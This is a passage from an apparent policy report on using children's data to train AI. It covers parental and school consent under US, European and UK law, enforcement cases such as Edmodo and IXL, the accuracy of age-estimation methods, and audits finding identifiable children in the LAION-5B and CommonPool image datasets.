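More recent figures from Australia are similar. *Children and social media*, by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 in a September 2024 national survey had used social media or messaging services that year. Of those, 40% had their own account, and 80% of the account holders had help setting it up. eSafety (2025) adds that 54% of the children who used social media did so through a parent's or carer's account. A developer who excludes minors' accounts from a training set would keep those children's data, because the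 accounts belong to adults.

### Parents who post, and children who are not asked

Parents also decide what to publish about their children. The Irish and French data protection regulators commissioned *Sharenting Research* (O'Leary and Marechal, 2026), an online survey of 1,028 parents in Ireland and 1,019 in France that the polling company Ipsos B&A ran in the autumn of 2025. About three-quarters of the parents had shared something about their children online in the past year.

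Among parents in Ireland and France who shared posts about their children, around 40% said they never or rarely asked the child's permission, and only 15% in each country said they always did. Some of this is unavoidable, since many of the parents had children under five. Parents probably also overstate how often they ask. In Ireland, 24% of sharing parents said their children did not know about the posts, as did 21% in France.

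Most of these pictures are unlikely to reach a scraped dataset. WhatsApp was the most common place to share, and only 8% of sharing parents in Ireland and 7% in France typically let anyone see their posts. About a fifth of parents who call themselves influencers posted publicly, compared with 6% of other parents. The influencers were also more than three times as likely to regret something they had posted.

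In the survey, 55% of parents in Ireland and 44% in France chose deepfakes made from their children's photographs as a risk of posting, but only 38% and 25% chose data harvesting by companies. This suggests that parents worry more about a stranger misusing a picture than about a company collecting it. O'Leary and Marechal did not include AI training in the list of risks, and neither they nor eSafety tested whether parents or children understand it. A company asking for consent to train on children's data therefore can't assume that parents know what it will do with the data or why that might matter.

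### Apps that do not wait for an answer

A parent's decision has no effect on data that an app sends before asking her. The largest measurement of this is now dated. In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free Android apps for children. They ran each app on phones modified to record what data it read and where it sent that data, while software tapped the screen at random as a young child might. No parent took part, so any data the apps sent left the phone without verifiable consent.

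About 5% of the apps sent location or contact details in this way, a clear violation. Around 19% sent persistent identifiers to outside companies whose terms banned using their code in children's apps. The researchers judged that 57% of the apps were potentially violating COPPA, a figure that includes apps with weaker evidence against them, such as poor security. Much of the sharing came from ready-made advertising and analytics code, which app developers may not have configured properly or fully understood.

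App stores have since tightened their rules for children's apps, so the percentages should not be read as current. The study tracked data leaving phones, but couldn't show whether anyone later trained a model on them. A regulator can still repeat its method without relying on a company's description of its own practices. But once data are on a company's servers, an outside test can't show whether the company trains on them after a parent has refused.

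### Consent or limits on use

Critics of parental consent say it shifts the work of protecting children from companies to families. A parent with two children and twenty apps would have to read twenty notices, usually while a child waits to play, and then keep track of changes to them. The company writes the notice, knows what the model will do and can ask again if the parent refuses. The burden is heavier for parents who lack a bank card or identity document, or who know little English.

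Supporters of parental consent reply that families differ. The Future of Privacy Forum credits consent with letting parents adapt online experiences to a particular child. A mother whose son stammers may gladly contribute his recordings because existing software fails to recognise his speech, while another mother may want no recordings of her child kept. Neither a ban on training nor unrestricted training would respect both choices.

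This is a good argument for asking parents about a specific project, but a much weaker one for relying on consent as the main protection in ordinary apps. The BabyView families dealt with researchers about one dataset, whereas a parent facing a sign-up screen has a few seconds and no one to question. The argument also doesn't show that parents should be able to consent to everything. They can't waive COPPA's ban on demanding more data than an activity needs, and few people think they should be able to.

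The main alternative to parental consent is to limit what companies may do, even if a parent agrees to more. A law could forbid companies from selling children's recordings for training, set a maximum retention period, or allow training only for the service the child is using. Such limits would protect children whose parents never read the notice. Parents also wouldn't have to hand over identity documents to prove that they may refuse.

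Australia has tried a different kind of flat rule. Since 10 December 2025, ten social media platforms have had to stop under-16s from having accounts, even with parental consent. About six weeks after the rule took effect, the regulator eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 for *Under the new age restrictions* (2026). It reported that fewer children had accounts, but that a substantial proportion of under-16s had kept theirs.

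A limit on training with children's data would avoid part of the problem with banning children's accounts. Children have a strong reason to get around a ban, and Rescorla and colleagues note that parents may help them, but few children would lie about their age so that a company could train on their chats. However, a child who lied to open an account would still appear in the data as an adult, so the company would need another way to recognise her data before it could apply the limit.

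The two approaches can be combined. A legislator could ban resale and indefinite storage outright, and keep verified consent for uses that a reasonable parent might want, such as improving a reading app's recogniser. Parents would then get fewer requests, and each would deserve more of their attention. But a ban would also make some useful projects unlawful even when families are willing, so a sensible one would exempt research that an ethics board has approved.

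## Can a school consent for its pupils?

When a nine-year-old in Ohio writes an essay on her school's software, her parents usually haven't chosen the product or seen its terms. A teacher or the school district signed up for it. The FTC lets the school authorise the data collection in the parents' place, as long as the company uses the data only for education. By signing up once, a district can therefore let a company collect the writing of thousands of children. Whether the company may train models on that writing depends largely on what counts as an educational use.

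### Where the school's authority comes from

The COPPA Rule's list of exceptions to parental consent does not include schools. The practice of schools consenting for pupils rests on a passage in the FTC's 1999 explanation of the original Rule. *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023), a Department of Justice complaint against an education company, describes the passage as allowing a school to consent as the parents' agent or to act as an intermediary that collects their consent. The company must first tell the school how it will collect, use and disclose the data, and may then presume that the school has the parents' agreement. The school can consent only to educational uses, so the company must ask the parents directly about any other commercial use.

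In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding school authorisation to the Rule as a formal exception. Its draft would have let companies use pupils' data to maintain, develop, support, improve or diagnose the service a school had authorised, if the use was directly related to that service. The exception would not have covered advertising or other commercial purposes unrelated to a child's education.

The FTC left all of this out of the 2025 amendments because it did not want its rules to conflict with any new ones from the US Department of Education. The department had said in autumn 2024 that it planned to change its regulations on student records, including the provisions on giving records to third parties. The FTC still enforces COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

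### The student records law

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 generally requires schools and universities that receive federal education funding to get written consent before disclosing personal information from education records. A parent gives this consent until the student turns 18 or goes to university. Unlike COPPA, FERPA also protects teenagers' records.

Education companies usually rely on FERPA's exception for "school officials", which can include online educational services (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under the Department of Education's regulations, a company qualifies only if it does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own staff, and if the school directly controls how it uses and keeps the records. Marking essays is such a job, but building a product to sell to other schools is not. The company may use the records only for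 the purpose for which the school disclosed them.

FERPA is weaker in practice than it appears, because its duties fall mainly on the school. The US Department of Education can withdraw a school's funding or bar a company from that school's records for at least five years, but parents can't sue under the Act. Schools may also disclose de-identified records without consent. A developer could train on essays disclosed this way, but it is difficult to remove every identifying detail from a child's writing about her own life.

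The Department of Education is late with the FERPA changes for which the FTC postponed its own rule. The department had aimed to publish a proposal in January 2026, according to EDUCAUSE's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025). The law firm Nixon Peabody, in *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), gives September as the new target and lists disclosures to vendors and the definition of education records among the subjects. The firm also thinks the proposal might let parents sue schools. NAICU, an association of private colleges, explains in *Administration Unveils Plans for Multiple Rulemakings, Civil Rights Overhaul* (2026) that a large budget law took up much of the department's rule-writing capacity over the past year. The department does not appear to have published a FERPA proposal by early December 2026.

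### The Edmodo case

Edmodo ran virtual classrooms where teachers set quizzes and assignments, shared materials and sent messages to pupils. Any teacher could use the free version without the school's approval, while schools and districts signed contracts for the paid one. The company estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the platform in 2020.

Pupils registered for Edmodo with a name and an email address. Edmodo also asked for phone numbers until July 2020 and then, for about three months, for dates of birth. Pupils could add their school, their location and a photograph. The company automatically collected cookies, IP addresses and device details. From at least 2018 until September 2022, it used device identifiers to show advertisements to pupils on the free version, and it let advertising partners collect pupils' IP addresses.

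A teacher signing up for the free version saw small print stating that she agreed to the terms of service and privacy policy, but she didn't have to open either. The terms stated, at the bottom of the second page, that teachers and schools were "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA and had to get written consent from every parent. They offered a sample permission slip but didn't link to it. Some schools did write to parents, but wrongly told them that the platform had no advertisements.

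The Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, argued that Edmodo could not rely on schools in either of their permitted roles. Teachers could not consent as the parents' agents, because Edmodo had not told them what it collected and because advertising is not educational. They could not serve as intermediaries either, because Edmodo had not properly explained the task or checked whether anyone had done it. The company had also kept data from about 36 million student accounts, of which only one million were active in 2020. The department also argued that passing legal duties to schools in this way was an unfair practice, a claim the FTC had never made before about a company's dealings with schools.

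Edmodo's advertisements were contextual, meaning they were based on the page rather than on a profile of the child. A children's game may use device identifiers for such advertising without asking parents, because it counts as support for the service's internal operations under the COPPA Rule. But the government's view was that a school could not authorise contextual advertising. A company therefore can't assume that a use is educational just because it counts as support for internal operations.

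Edmodo settled without admitting or denying the allegations. A judge in the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 27 June 2023 (*United States v. Edmodo, LLC*). He set a penalty of $6 million but suspended it because Edmodo couldn't pay. The company had closed its American service in September 2022, but the order still applies if it returns.

Edmodo may no longer use schools as intermediaries. To rely on a school's authorisation, it needs a written agreement that limits use of the data to educational purposes and describes what data Edmodo collects and how it will use them. A school employee must confirm that they have the authority to agree, and the school must be able to review the data, stop further use and have the data deleted. Edmodo had 60 days to destroy data from accounts without valid permission, and 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had built with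 children's data collected without it. It may normally keep pupils' data for no more than a year after its agreement with the school ends.

The order binds only Edmodo, and the government never had to prove its allegations at trial. The order is still the best guide to the FTC's position, and the FTC has urged other education companies to study it.

### Three uses of a pupil's essay

The Edmodo order defines an educational purpose as "any use related to a Child's education". The definition excludes commercial purposes unrelated to providing the service the school requested, such as advertising or building user profiles. It predates most schools' use of generative AI and does not mention model training, so how it applies to the nine-year-old's essay is open to interpretation.

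Suppose the writing tool keeps flagging pupils' surnames as spelling mistakes, and engineers use the essays where this happened to correct the model. The school can very probably authorise this use, because it asked for a tool that marks essays and the correction makes the tool mark them properly. The FTC's 2024 draft would have made clear that the school can do so.

Now suppose the company uses the same essays to train a tutoring chatbot that it will sell to families. The company should ask her parents for consent, even though it could argue that a tutor is educational. The order refers to "a Child's education", which most naturally means the education of the child whose data the company uses, and the girl gains nothing from a product her school never requested. An improved version of the writing tool, which her school will receive next year, is harder to decide. The draft's words "developing"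 and "improving" would probably have covered it, but under the present guidance a company has to argue that this use is covered.

Finally, the company might supply the essays to an outside developer that wants to train a general-purpose model. This is a commercial use unrelated to the writing tool. Disclosing the essays for AI training also needs a parent's separate consent, and it is hard to see how a school could give that. The answer would be different if the developer used the essays only to mark them for the school.

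State laws set different limits on how education companies may use pupils' information. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, passed in 2014 and widely copied, bans these companies from selling the information or using it for targeted advertising. It expressly lets them use the information to maintain, develop and improve their own service. They may also use de-identified information to improve their other educational products, and share it in aggregated form to help develop educational services elsewhere. Under another California law, a company under contract with a school district may use pupils' records only as the contract requires or permits, so a district can forbid training on them.

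New York's rules for companies that contract with public schools are much stricter. They prohibit using identifiable student data for a "commercial or marketing purpose", which the state's regulations define to include developing or improving products or services for students. Read literally, this definition could prevent a company from using the surnames to correct its model, although the company could argue that repairing a tool is part of supplying it.

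| Use of pupils' essays | FTC approach | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in the school's writing tool | The school can authorise it | Allowed | Uncertain |
| Training a new educational product | Parents must consent | Allowed with de-identified essays | Prohibited with identifiable essays |
| Supplying an outside model developer | Parents must consent separately | No sale, but aggregated, de-identified data may go towards educational services | Prohibited with identifiable essays |

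A company has to meet both federal and state requirements. For pupils aged 13 or over, COPPA doesn't apply, so the limits come from FERPA, state law and the school's contract.

### Parents who say they never agreed

In May 2024 several parents sued IXL Learning, whose software is part of the curriculum in their children's schools in Kansas. They allege that IXL collected and made money from the data of millions of children without parental consent, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. IXL asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration because the school districts had accepted terms of service that required it. There was no evidence that anyone had shown the terms to the parents.

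The trial court refused, and IXL appealed. On 13 April 2026, in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc*, three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the schools had not acted as the parents' agents. IXL had relied on a sentence in which schools said they could consent for parents. Under California law, a supposed agent can't create authority merely by claiming to have it. The sentence also covered only data collection, so it would not have allowed schools to give up parents' access to the courts.

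IXL also relied on the FTC's 1999 explanation. The judges replied that letting a company presume a school has obtained parents' consent does not make the school the parents' agent. The FTC had filed a brief against IXL's reading, and Ferguson, one of its commissioners at the time, added that the law generally does not bind people to contracts they did not consent to. This is compatible with the government's statement in the Edmodo case that schools may act as parents' agents, because a parent can appoint a school as an agent but a company can't assume that she has done so.

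However, the court reversed the trial judge on whether the parents could be bound by IXL's terms through their own conduct. Under California law, someone who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a contract can become bound by its terms. In their lawsuit, the parents quoted IXL's terms and said that their children still used the software, so IXL argued that the parents had accepted the terms once they knew about them. The trial judge had answered that parents don't act voluntarily when school is compulsory. The Ninth Circuit held that the parents must prove they didn't act voluntarily, and noted that Kansas requires children to attend school but doesn't require them to use IXL. It sent the case back to determine what each parent knew or should reasonably have known, and whether each child kept using the software.

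Under that part of the ruling, a parent who objects to the terms may have to take their child off the software to avoid accepting them. A parent who never reads the terms may still be bound by the arbitration clause if they should reasonably have known about it. The decision is not a binding precedent, and it concerns only arbitration, so it leaves open whether the schools' authorisation was enough for the data collection itself.

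PowerSchool, which sells school software across the United States, has faced several lawsuits, including one over Naviance, its platform for planning university applications and careers. In 2023, a Chicago pupil alleged that Naviance let an analytics company, Heap, intercept students' communications. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026) lists names, photographs and survey responses among the data allegedly sent to Heap, Google and Microsoft. According to Government Technology, Chicago's schools required pupils to use Naviance, so they could not opt out.

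The defendants, which included the Chicago Board of Education, agreed in February 2026 to pay $17.25 million, according to K-12 Dive. PowerSchool still denies liability. The class has more than ten million members, so if all claimed, each would get less than two dollars. The deletion terms are worth more to pupils. After final judgment, PowerSchool must tell Heap, Google, Microsoft and another analytics company to delete the students' data within ten days, according to the PowerSchool Naviance Settlement website. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the settlement would not be final until August at the earliest.

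In a separate case, Seattle mother Emily Cherkin and other parents accuse PowerSchool of profiting from pupils' data without proper consent. A judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025 but let important privacy claims go ahead, according to *The PowerSchool Privacy Lawsuit*, a post by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services. ParentMap's *Seattle Mom Sues PowerSchool Over Student Data Privacy in Schoology, Naviance Platforms*, updated in June 2026, describes the case as ongoing.

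On 17 February 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a similar case that other parents had brought against Renaissance Learning, because the parents had not adequately set out their claims under wiretapping, privacy and consumer-protection law. Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026) lists six kinds of claim that failed. Parents have to rely on these laws because neither COPPA nor FERPA lets them sue. The laws deal with interception and disclosure, so they fit hidden tracking code much better than a company training its own model on essays it received openly.

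### Europe and the UK

A state school in Europe or the UK usually doesn't need to consent for its pupils, because it doesn't rely on consent to process their data. Teaching is a public task laid down in law, and the GDPR allows the data processing necessary for it. Consent would be a poor ground anyway, because a pupil can hardly refuse the software her teacher uses to set homework. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the controller is a public authority. Parents can still object under Article 21, though that right isn't absolute.

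The public task belongs to the school, not its supplier. A company that marks essays for a school becomes a controller if it trains its own product on those essays. It then needs its own legal ground, and the school needs a ground for handing them over.

Denmark's data protection authority applied this reasoning in January 2024 to 53 municipalities whose schools used Google's laptops and software. It found that Danish law let the municipalities share pupils' data so that Google could provide the service and keep it secure, but not so that it could improve its products or develop new features. Danish schools therefore could not approve some uses of data for product improvement that the FTC's 2024 draft would have allowed.

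In England, copyright gives families a further say. In its guidance on generative AI, updated in 2025, the Department for Education tells schools not to let anyone train AI on pupils' original work without permission, unless a copyright exception applies. A pupil owns the copyright in her essay, so she must give the permission, or a parent must if she is too young. A teacher who pastes 30 essays into a free chatbot for marking may break this rule, since many such services train on what users enter. In its standards for AI products in schools, the department also expects suppliers to get permission before they use pupils' work for training or product development.

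The English approach restores the choice over training that the public-task ground takes away. But it covers only work original enough for copyright, such as essays, stories and drawings. For other data useful for training an automated tutor, such as a pupil's quiz scores or the time she spent on each question, her family must rely on data protection law.

In November 2026 the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on AI in education. *AI and Education*, a summary by the French regulator CNIL, which chairs the assembly's working group on digital education, lists 11 principles in the resolution, including a legal basis with strict limits on purpose, the child's best interests, impact assessments, and proper contracts with suppliers. The authorities also made six commitments, such as promoting the resolution in their own countries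 and stressing the need for a legal framework for AI in schools. The resolution does not bind schools or companies. It may be most useful in purchasing, because a school that copies strict purpose limits into its contracts can enforce them without waiting for a regulator.

### Should parents decide about each product?

Schools have good reasons not to ask every family about every product. A teacher with 28 pupils and ten online tools would need 280 answers. Some parents would not reply, probably in most cases because they were busy or couldn't read the form rather than because they objected. The teacher would then have to leave their children out or prepare a second version of the lesson. The Department of Justice acknowledged this burden in the Edmodo complaint, where it described many schools as short of resources and counted staff time spent on COPPA as a loss to children's education.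 A school district can also employ a lawyer and insist on deletion terms, which no parent could do alone.

In *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, Goldman proposes that legislators remove the need for individual consent and make education companies accept demanding minimum standards in return. He expects that some states could pass such a law but that Congress could not.

The parents object that the school gave away something that did not belong to it. Schools choose software for its price and its usefulness in class, but the pupils are harmed if the supplier misuses the data. The Edmodo case also suggests that a school's agreement can be as uninformed as a parent's, since teachers accepted terms they did not have to open.

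The schools' argument is convincing for the software itself, but much less so for training. If a company leaves one girl's essays out of its training set, she still gets them marked, and her teacher has no second lesson to prepare. A school could therefore authorise the writing tool and the correction of its faults, and leave parents to decide whether the company may build anything else from their children's work. If the company doesn't have the parents' addresses, the school would have to forward the request. This would add some work for the school office, but nobody would need to chase parents who didn't answer, because the company could treat silence as a refusal.

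## How can developers tell which data come from children?

A school's software supplier usually knows how old its users are because the school enrols them by class, but most other developers do not know their users' ages. COPPA applies to a general-purpose chatbot only if the operator knows that a user is a child, and Meta's promise to leave minors out of its European training data depends on recognising their accounts. Data scraped from the web are often not linked to an account.

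### Ways of checking an account holder's age

The simplest method is to ask users their age. The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says report* (2026) describes findings by the charity CyberSafeKids that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram still rely solely on a declared age when someone opens an account. Children can give a false date of birth, often with a parent's help, so companies are also looking for children among their existing users. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) names Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox among those increasing their efforts.

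| Method | Extra data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared age | A date of birth | Children can lie |
| Identity document | Name, document and often a matching selfie | Many children have no document, and some can borrow one |
| Facial estimation | A photograph or short video | Estimates for young adults are typically two to five years out |
| Behavioural prediction | No new data, but a new use of activity records and sometimes messages | Some teenagers behave like adults online, and some adults like teenagers |

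Identity documents such as driving licences work better for proving that someone is an adult than for finding children, because a 13-year-old who wants to prove that she isn't 12 may not have one. For young users, companies therefore depend heavily on the two methods that only estimate age.

### How accurate is facial estimation?

Facial age estimation software learns from photographs of people whose ages are known, and predicts the age of a new face without trying to identify the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that developers submit. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests, which use about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, immigration offices and border crossings.

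The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated and the true age. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years a decade later. In the August 2025 edition, errors for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 to 10.5 years, depending on the program and the photographs. One program was off by an average of 2.8 years on arrest photographs and 10.5 years on visa photographs, so a company can't assume that an advertised error rate will hold for its own users' selfies.

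As Hanaoka and colleagues point out, an average error doesn't show how many minors pass as adults. Services with an age limit of 18 often add a margin, accepting only people who look at least 25 and asking everyone else for more proof. In the August 2025 edition, one program from the British company Yoti judged 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older. The weakest program passed more than a third of each group. The best programs have improved quickly. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, the lowest error rate on this test was 4.7% in NIST's first round in May 2024. The site's article *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a rate of 1.7% two years later.

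A safety margin is much harder to use at COPPA's limit of 13. A service could accept only children who look at least 16, but it would turn away many 13- to 15-year-olds who have no document to prove their age. Without a margin, error rates are higher. In the May 2024 round, programs mistook between 5.5% and 23.1% of under-13s for older children, as Biometric Update reported. That October, a newer Yoti program made this mistake for 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 and recognised only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds as being in that age group, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

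Those figures are two years old, and newer programs are probably better. But a program that estimates adults' ages accurately isn't necessarily as accurate with children. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* describes a February 2026 program that had the lowest error for South Asian women and for West Africans of both sexes, yet ranked 15th for errors on 8- to 12-year-olds.

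The NIST tests also leave out much of what can happen when a child takes an age check at home. Officials took most of the photographs, and the tests don't cover make-up, disguises or a child holding up a picture of a parent. On the other hand, they give a program only one image, while a real service can ask for another if the first is blurred.

Developers can estimate age from photographs more accurately by collecting more data. When NIST gave one program an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age, its average error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years, according to NIST's slides. To get this improvement, a company would have to keep a dated photograph of every user, whereas it could otherwise delete each picture as soon as it had estimated the person's age.

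### Predicting age from behaviour

In January 2026 OpenAI began using behaviour to predict which ChatGPT accounts belong to under-18s. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the age of the account, the hours when someone is active, usage over time and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people discuss. If OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the protections for teenagers. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside firm. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction.

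OpenAI's announcement gave no error rate, but according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sherwood News, the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would mean the company treats about 12 million of them as adults. The error rate dates from early 2026, and OpenAI may have reduced it since. The system also mistakes adults for minors, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with the restrictions for teenagers.

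Correctly predicting that a user is a teenager doesn't necessarily keep her chats out of training. The help page lists content limits and no advertising among the effects of being placed in the teenage group. Training is a separate setting, which the teenager or a parent with a linked account can switch off.

### A million accounts

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, 5% of them held by children, and wants to train a model only on the adults' messages. Its classifier, a program that labels each account as a child's or an adult's, correctly identifies 90% of the children and wrongly flags 3% of the adults as children.

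| | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Adults | 28,500 | 921,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 73,500 | 926,500 | 1,000,000 |

If the company removes every flagged account, 926,500 remain, and 5,000 of them belong to children. This cuts the share of children from 5% to about 0.5%, but if each of those children has had 100 conversations with the service, 500,000 of their conversations will still enter the training set. The company therefore could not truthfully say "we do not train on children's data", but it could promise to remove accounts that it believes belong to children, and publish its estimate of how many it misses.

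Nearly four in ten of the flagged accounts belong to adults. That proportion depends on the share of users who are children as well as on the quality of the classifier. On a site where children hold 1% of accounts, the same classifier would flag 9,000 children and 29,700 adults, so more than three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

The company can catch more children by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it will also flag more adults. This is a serious problem when the classifier controls access, because each wrongly flagged adult loses features or has to upload a document. An adult whose messages are only left out of training loses nothing and needn't know. The company can therefore exclude accounts from training on much weaker evidence than it would use to restrict access. If it excluded 20% of adults in order to catch 99% of children, it would still have 760,000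 adult accounts to train on and would miss only 500 children.

A classifier this strict might also flag adults who write simply, such as people learning English or people with intellectual disabilities, and a model trained without their messages could work less well for them. The company can test for this before it discards any messages.

The classifier also misses children who use a parent's account, as many in the Australian survey did. It also keeps the parent's own messages about her son's epilepsy or her daughter's school reports.

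### Checking ages requires data about children

To measure the 90% figure in the example, the company must run the classifier on the accounts of children whose ages it already knows. If it tests 200 children and the classifier identifies 180 of them, its estimate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. The classifier would then miss between roughly 3,000 and 7,000 children among the million accounts. A more precise estimate requires data from more children.

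A company that wants to use less of children's data still has to use some of it to build and run the classifier. Developers need examples from children to build it, because a program can't learn to tell a 12-year-old's face from a 14-year-old's without photographs of both. Once the classifier is running, it has to analyse a child's messages or face to identify them as data the company shouldn't use.

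In its 2025 amendments to the COPPA Rule, the US FTC refused to make an exception for photographs taken to estimate age. A covered service therefore needed a parent's consent before photographing a user to check whether they were young enough to require it. A cautious company could avoid this problem by continuing to ask for a date of birth.

The FTC changed course on 25 February 2026 (Mayer Brown, *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA*, 2026). It announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. The policy covers age checks based on documents, facial estimates and predictions from other signals. It does not cover services aimed mainly at children, which must already treat every user as a child.

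The conditions require a company to use the information only to determine age and to delete it promptly afterwards. The company may share the information only with firms that promise in writing to protect it, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly. Its privacy policy must tell parents and children what it collects, and it must comply with the rest of the COPPA Rule. A company therefore can't keep children's selfies to train a general image model, and probably can't keep them to improve its age estimator.

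A company must also take reasonable steps to ensure that its method is "likely to provide reasonably accurate results". The FTC set no minimum accuracy rate, so it is unclear whether a method that misses one child in ten would qualify.

This is a sensible answer to the problem of needing consent to find out whether consent is necessary. Briefly scanning a child's face and then deleting the image is less intrusive than collecting her data for years as though she were an adult. But the policy only states how the FTC intends to use its discretion. It doesn't bind state attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA. The FTC planned to review the Rule itself, and the policy remains in force until the agency amends the Rule on this point or withdraws the policy.

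The policy also leaves general-audience services a reason not to check users' ages, because the FTC treats an estimate that a user is 11 as actual knowledge that the user is a child. Companies gain less from not knowing in Britain, where services likely to attract children must either establish users' ages or protect everyone.

### Children in scraped image collections

Scraped data rarely include people's ages, and the person who uploaded a picture is often not the person in it. The best evidence of what scraped datasets contain comes from outsiders who examined two that are open to inspection.

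In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, each with a caption. Developers have used it to train well-known image generators. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding links in it to 170 photographs of Brazilian children from at least ten states. One showed a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the information stored in the file gave both children's names and the hospital where the baby was born.

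A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) described 190 photographs of Australian children. A caption under a picture of two boys, aged three and four, gave their full names and their preschool in Perth. Families had posted some of the pictures, and schools or hired photographers others. Many did not seem to appear in ordinary web searches. One came from a YouTube video set to "unlisted", which keeps it out of search results. The court in Cologne had been reassured that Meta would use only posts that search engines could find, but many of the photographs in LAION-5B would not meet that test.

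LAION confirmed that the photographs were in its dataset and promised to remove them. It denied that models trained on the dataset could reproduce personal data word for word or image for image, and urged families to take the pictures off the web. Doing so would help somewhat, because LAION distributes links to pictures, and nobody can download a picture from a dead link. But families who have never heard of the dataset won't know to do this, and deleting the original doesn't affect copies that developers already have.

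In *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (September 2024), Human Rights Watch confirmed that LAION's new release no longer contained the photographs the group had reported, of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION could remove them because someone had found them by hand. The group also noted that it could do this work only because the dataset was open, and that outsiders cannot examine companies' private datasets.

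### What a sample can show

Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B for each report. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, gives the Australian sample as 5,850 links, or one in a million. Scaling up the results to the whole dataset gives implausible totals. Multiplying the 190 photographs of Australian children by a million would give 190 million, about 30 for every child in the country. The Brazilian sample would add another 170 million, and photographs of children from these two countries would make up 6% of a worldwide collection.

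The multiplication is valid only if the sample was random. Xataka On's *AI Models Are Being Trained With Photos of Children* quotes Hye Jung Han, the group's researcher, describing "a random set of about 5,000 images". The implausible total suggests that the images were not random in the statistical sense, and that she probably searched where such photographs were likely to be. The group did not explain in either report how it chose them. Its findings prove that identifiable children are in the dataset, which is enough to raise the legal questions, but they can't show how many there are.

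Finding no children in a small sample does not show that the full dataset contains few. If an auditor draws 5,000 images at random from LAION-5B and none shows a child, the true share could still be as high as about 0.06%, or about 3.5 million images. This estimate uses a standard statistical rule that divides three by the sample size.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions that overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. They downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the total, so their results support estimates about the whole collection. Using keyword searches, they found children's birth certificates and passports, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition.

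CommonPool's makers tried to protect people's privacy by warning that the collection very probably contained sensitive data, offering a way to opt out, and running face detection software so that the standard download script would blur every face the software found. To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none. The researchers looked at each of these and confirmed that 854 showed real human faces, including 48 that clearly showed children under 13.

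From the 854, they estimated that the full collection contains between 100 and 119 million images whose human faces the software had missed. They also estimated that about six million images, or between 4.5 and 8 million allowing for chance, show an unblurred face that clearly belongs to a child under 13. The real number is almost certainly higher, because the count leaves out faces that both detectors missed, children whose age was unclear, and images in which the first detector found one face but overlooked another. But most of the missed faces were small, so a stranger could not recognise all these children from the picture alone.

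CommonPool's makers also left face blurring optional. Anyone who downloads the collection can switch the blurring off and use the published face positions to extract the faces. The makers intended the collection for research, but the licence for its list of links allows commercial use.

### Brazil's order against Meta

Less than a month after the Brazilian findings, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta in a separate case to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' personal data, including photographs and posts. The order, issued on 2 July 2024, set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta had just changed its privacy policy to allow the training. The authority's preliminary view was that Meta had relied on an unsuitable legal ground, informed users poorly, made it too hard to object, and used children's and teenagers' data without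 adequate safeguards.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users and simplify its objection form. Meta also had to leave out data from the accounts of under-18s until the ANPD reached a final decision. Meta later offered much the same exclusion in Europe, and both exclusions depend on the ages that users declare.

### What filters catch and miss

Regulators increasingly expect scrapers to filter the data they collect, and the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines count filtering in a developer's favour. The credit a developer deserves for filtering depends on what the filter can detect.

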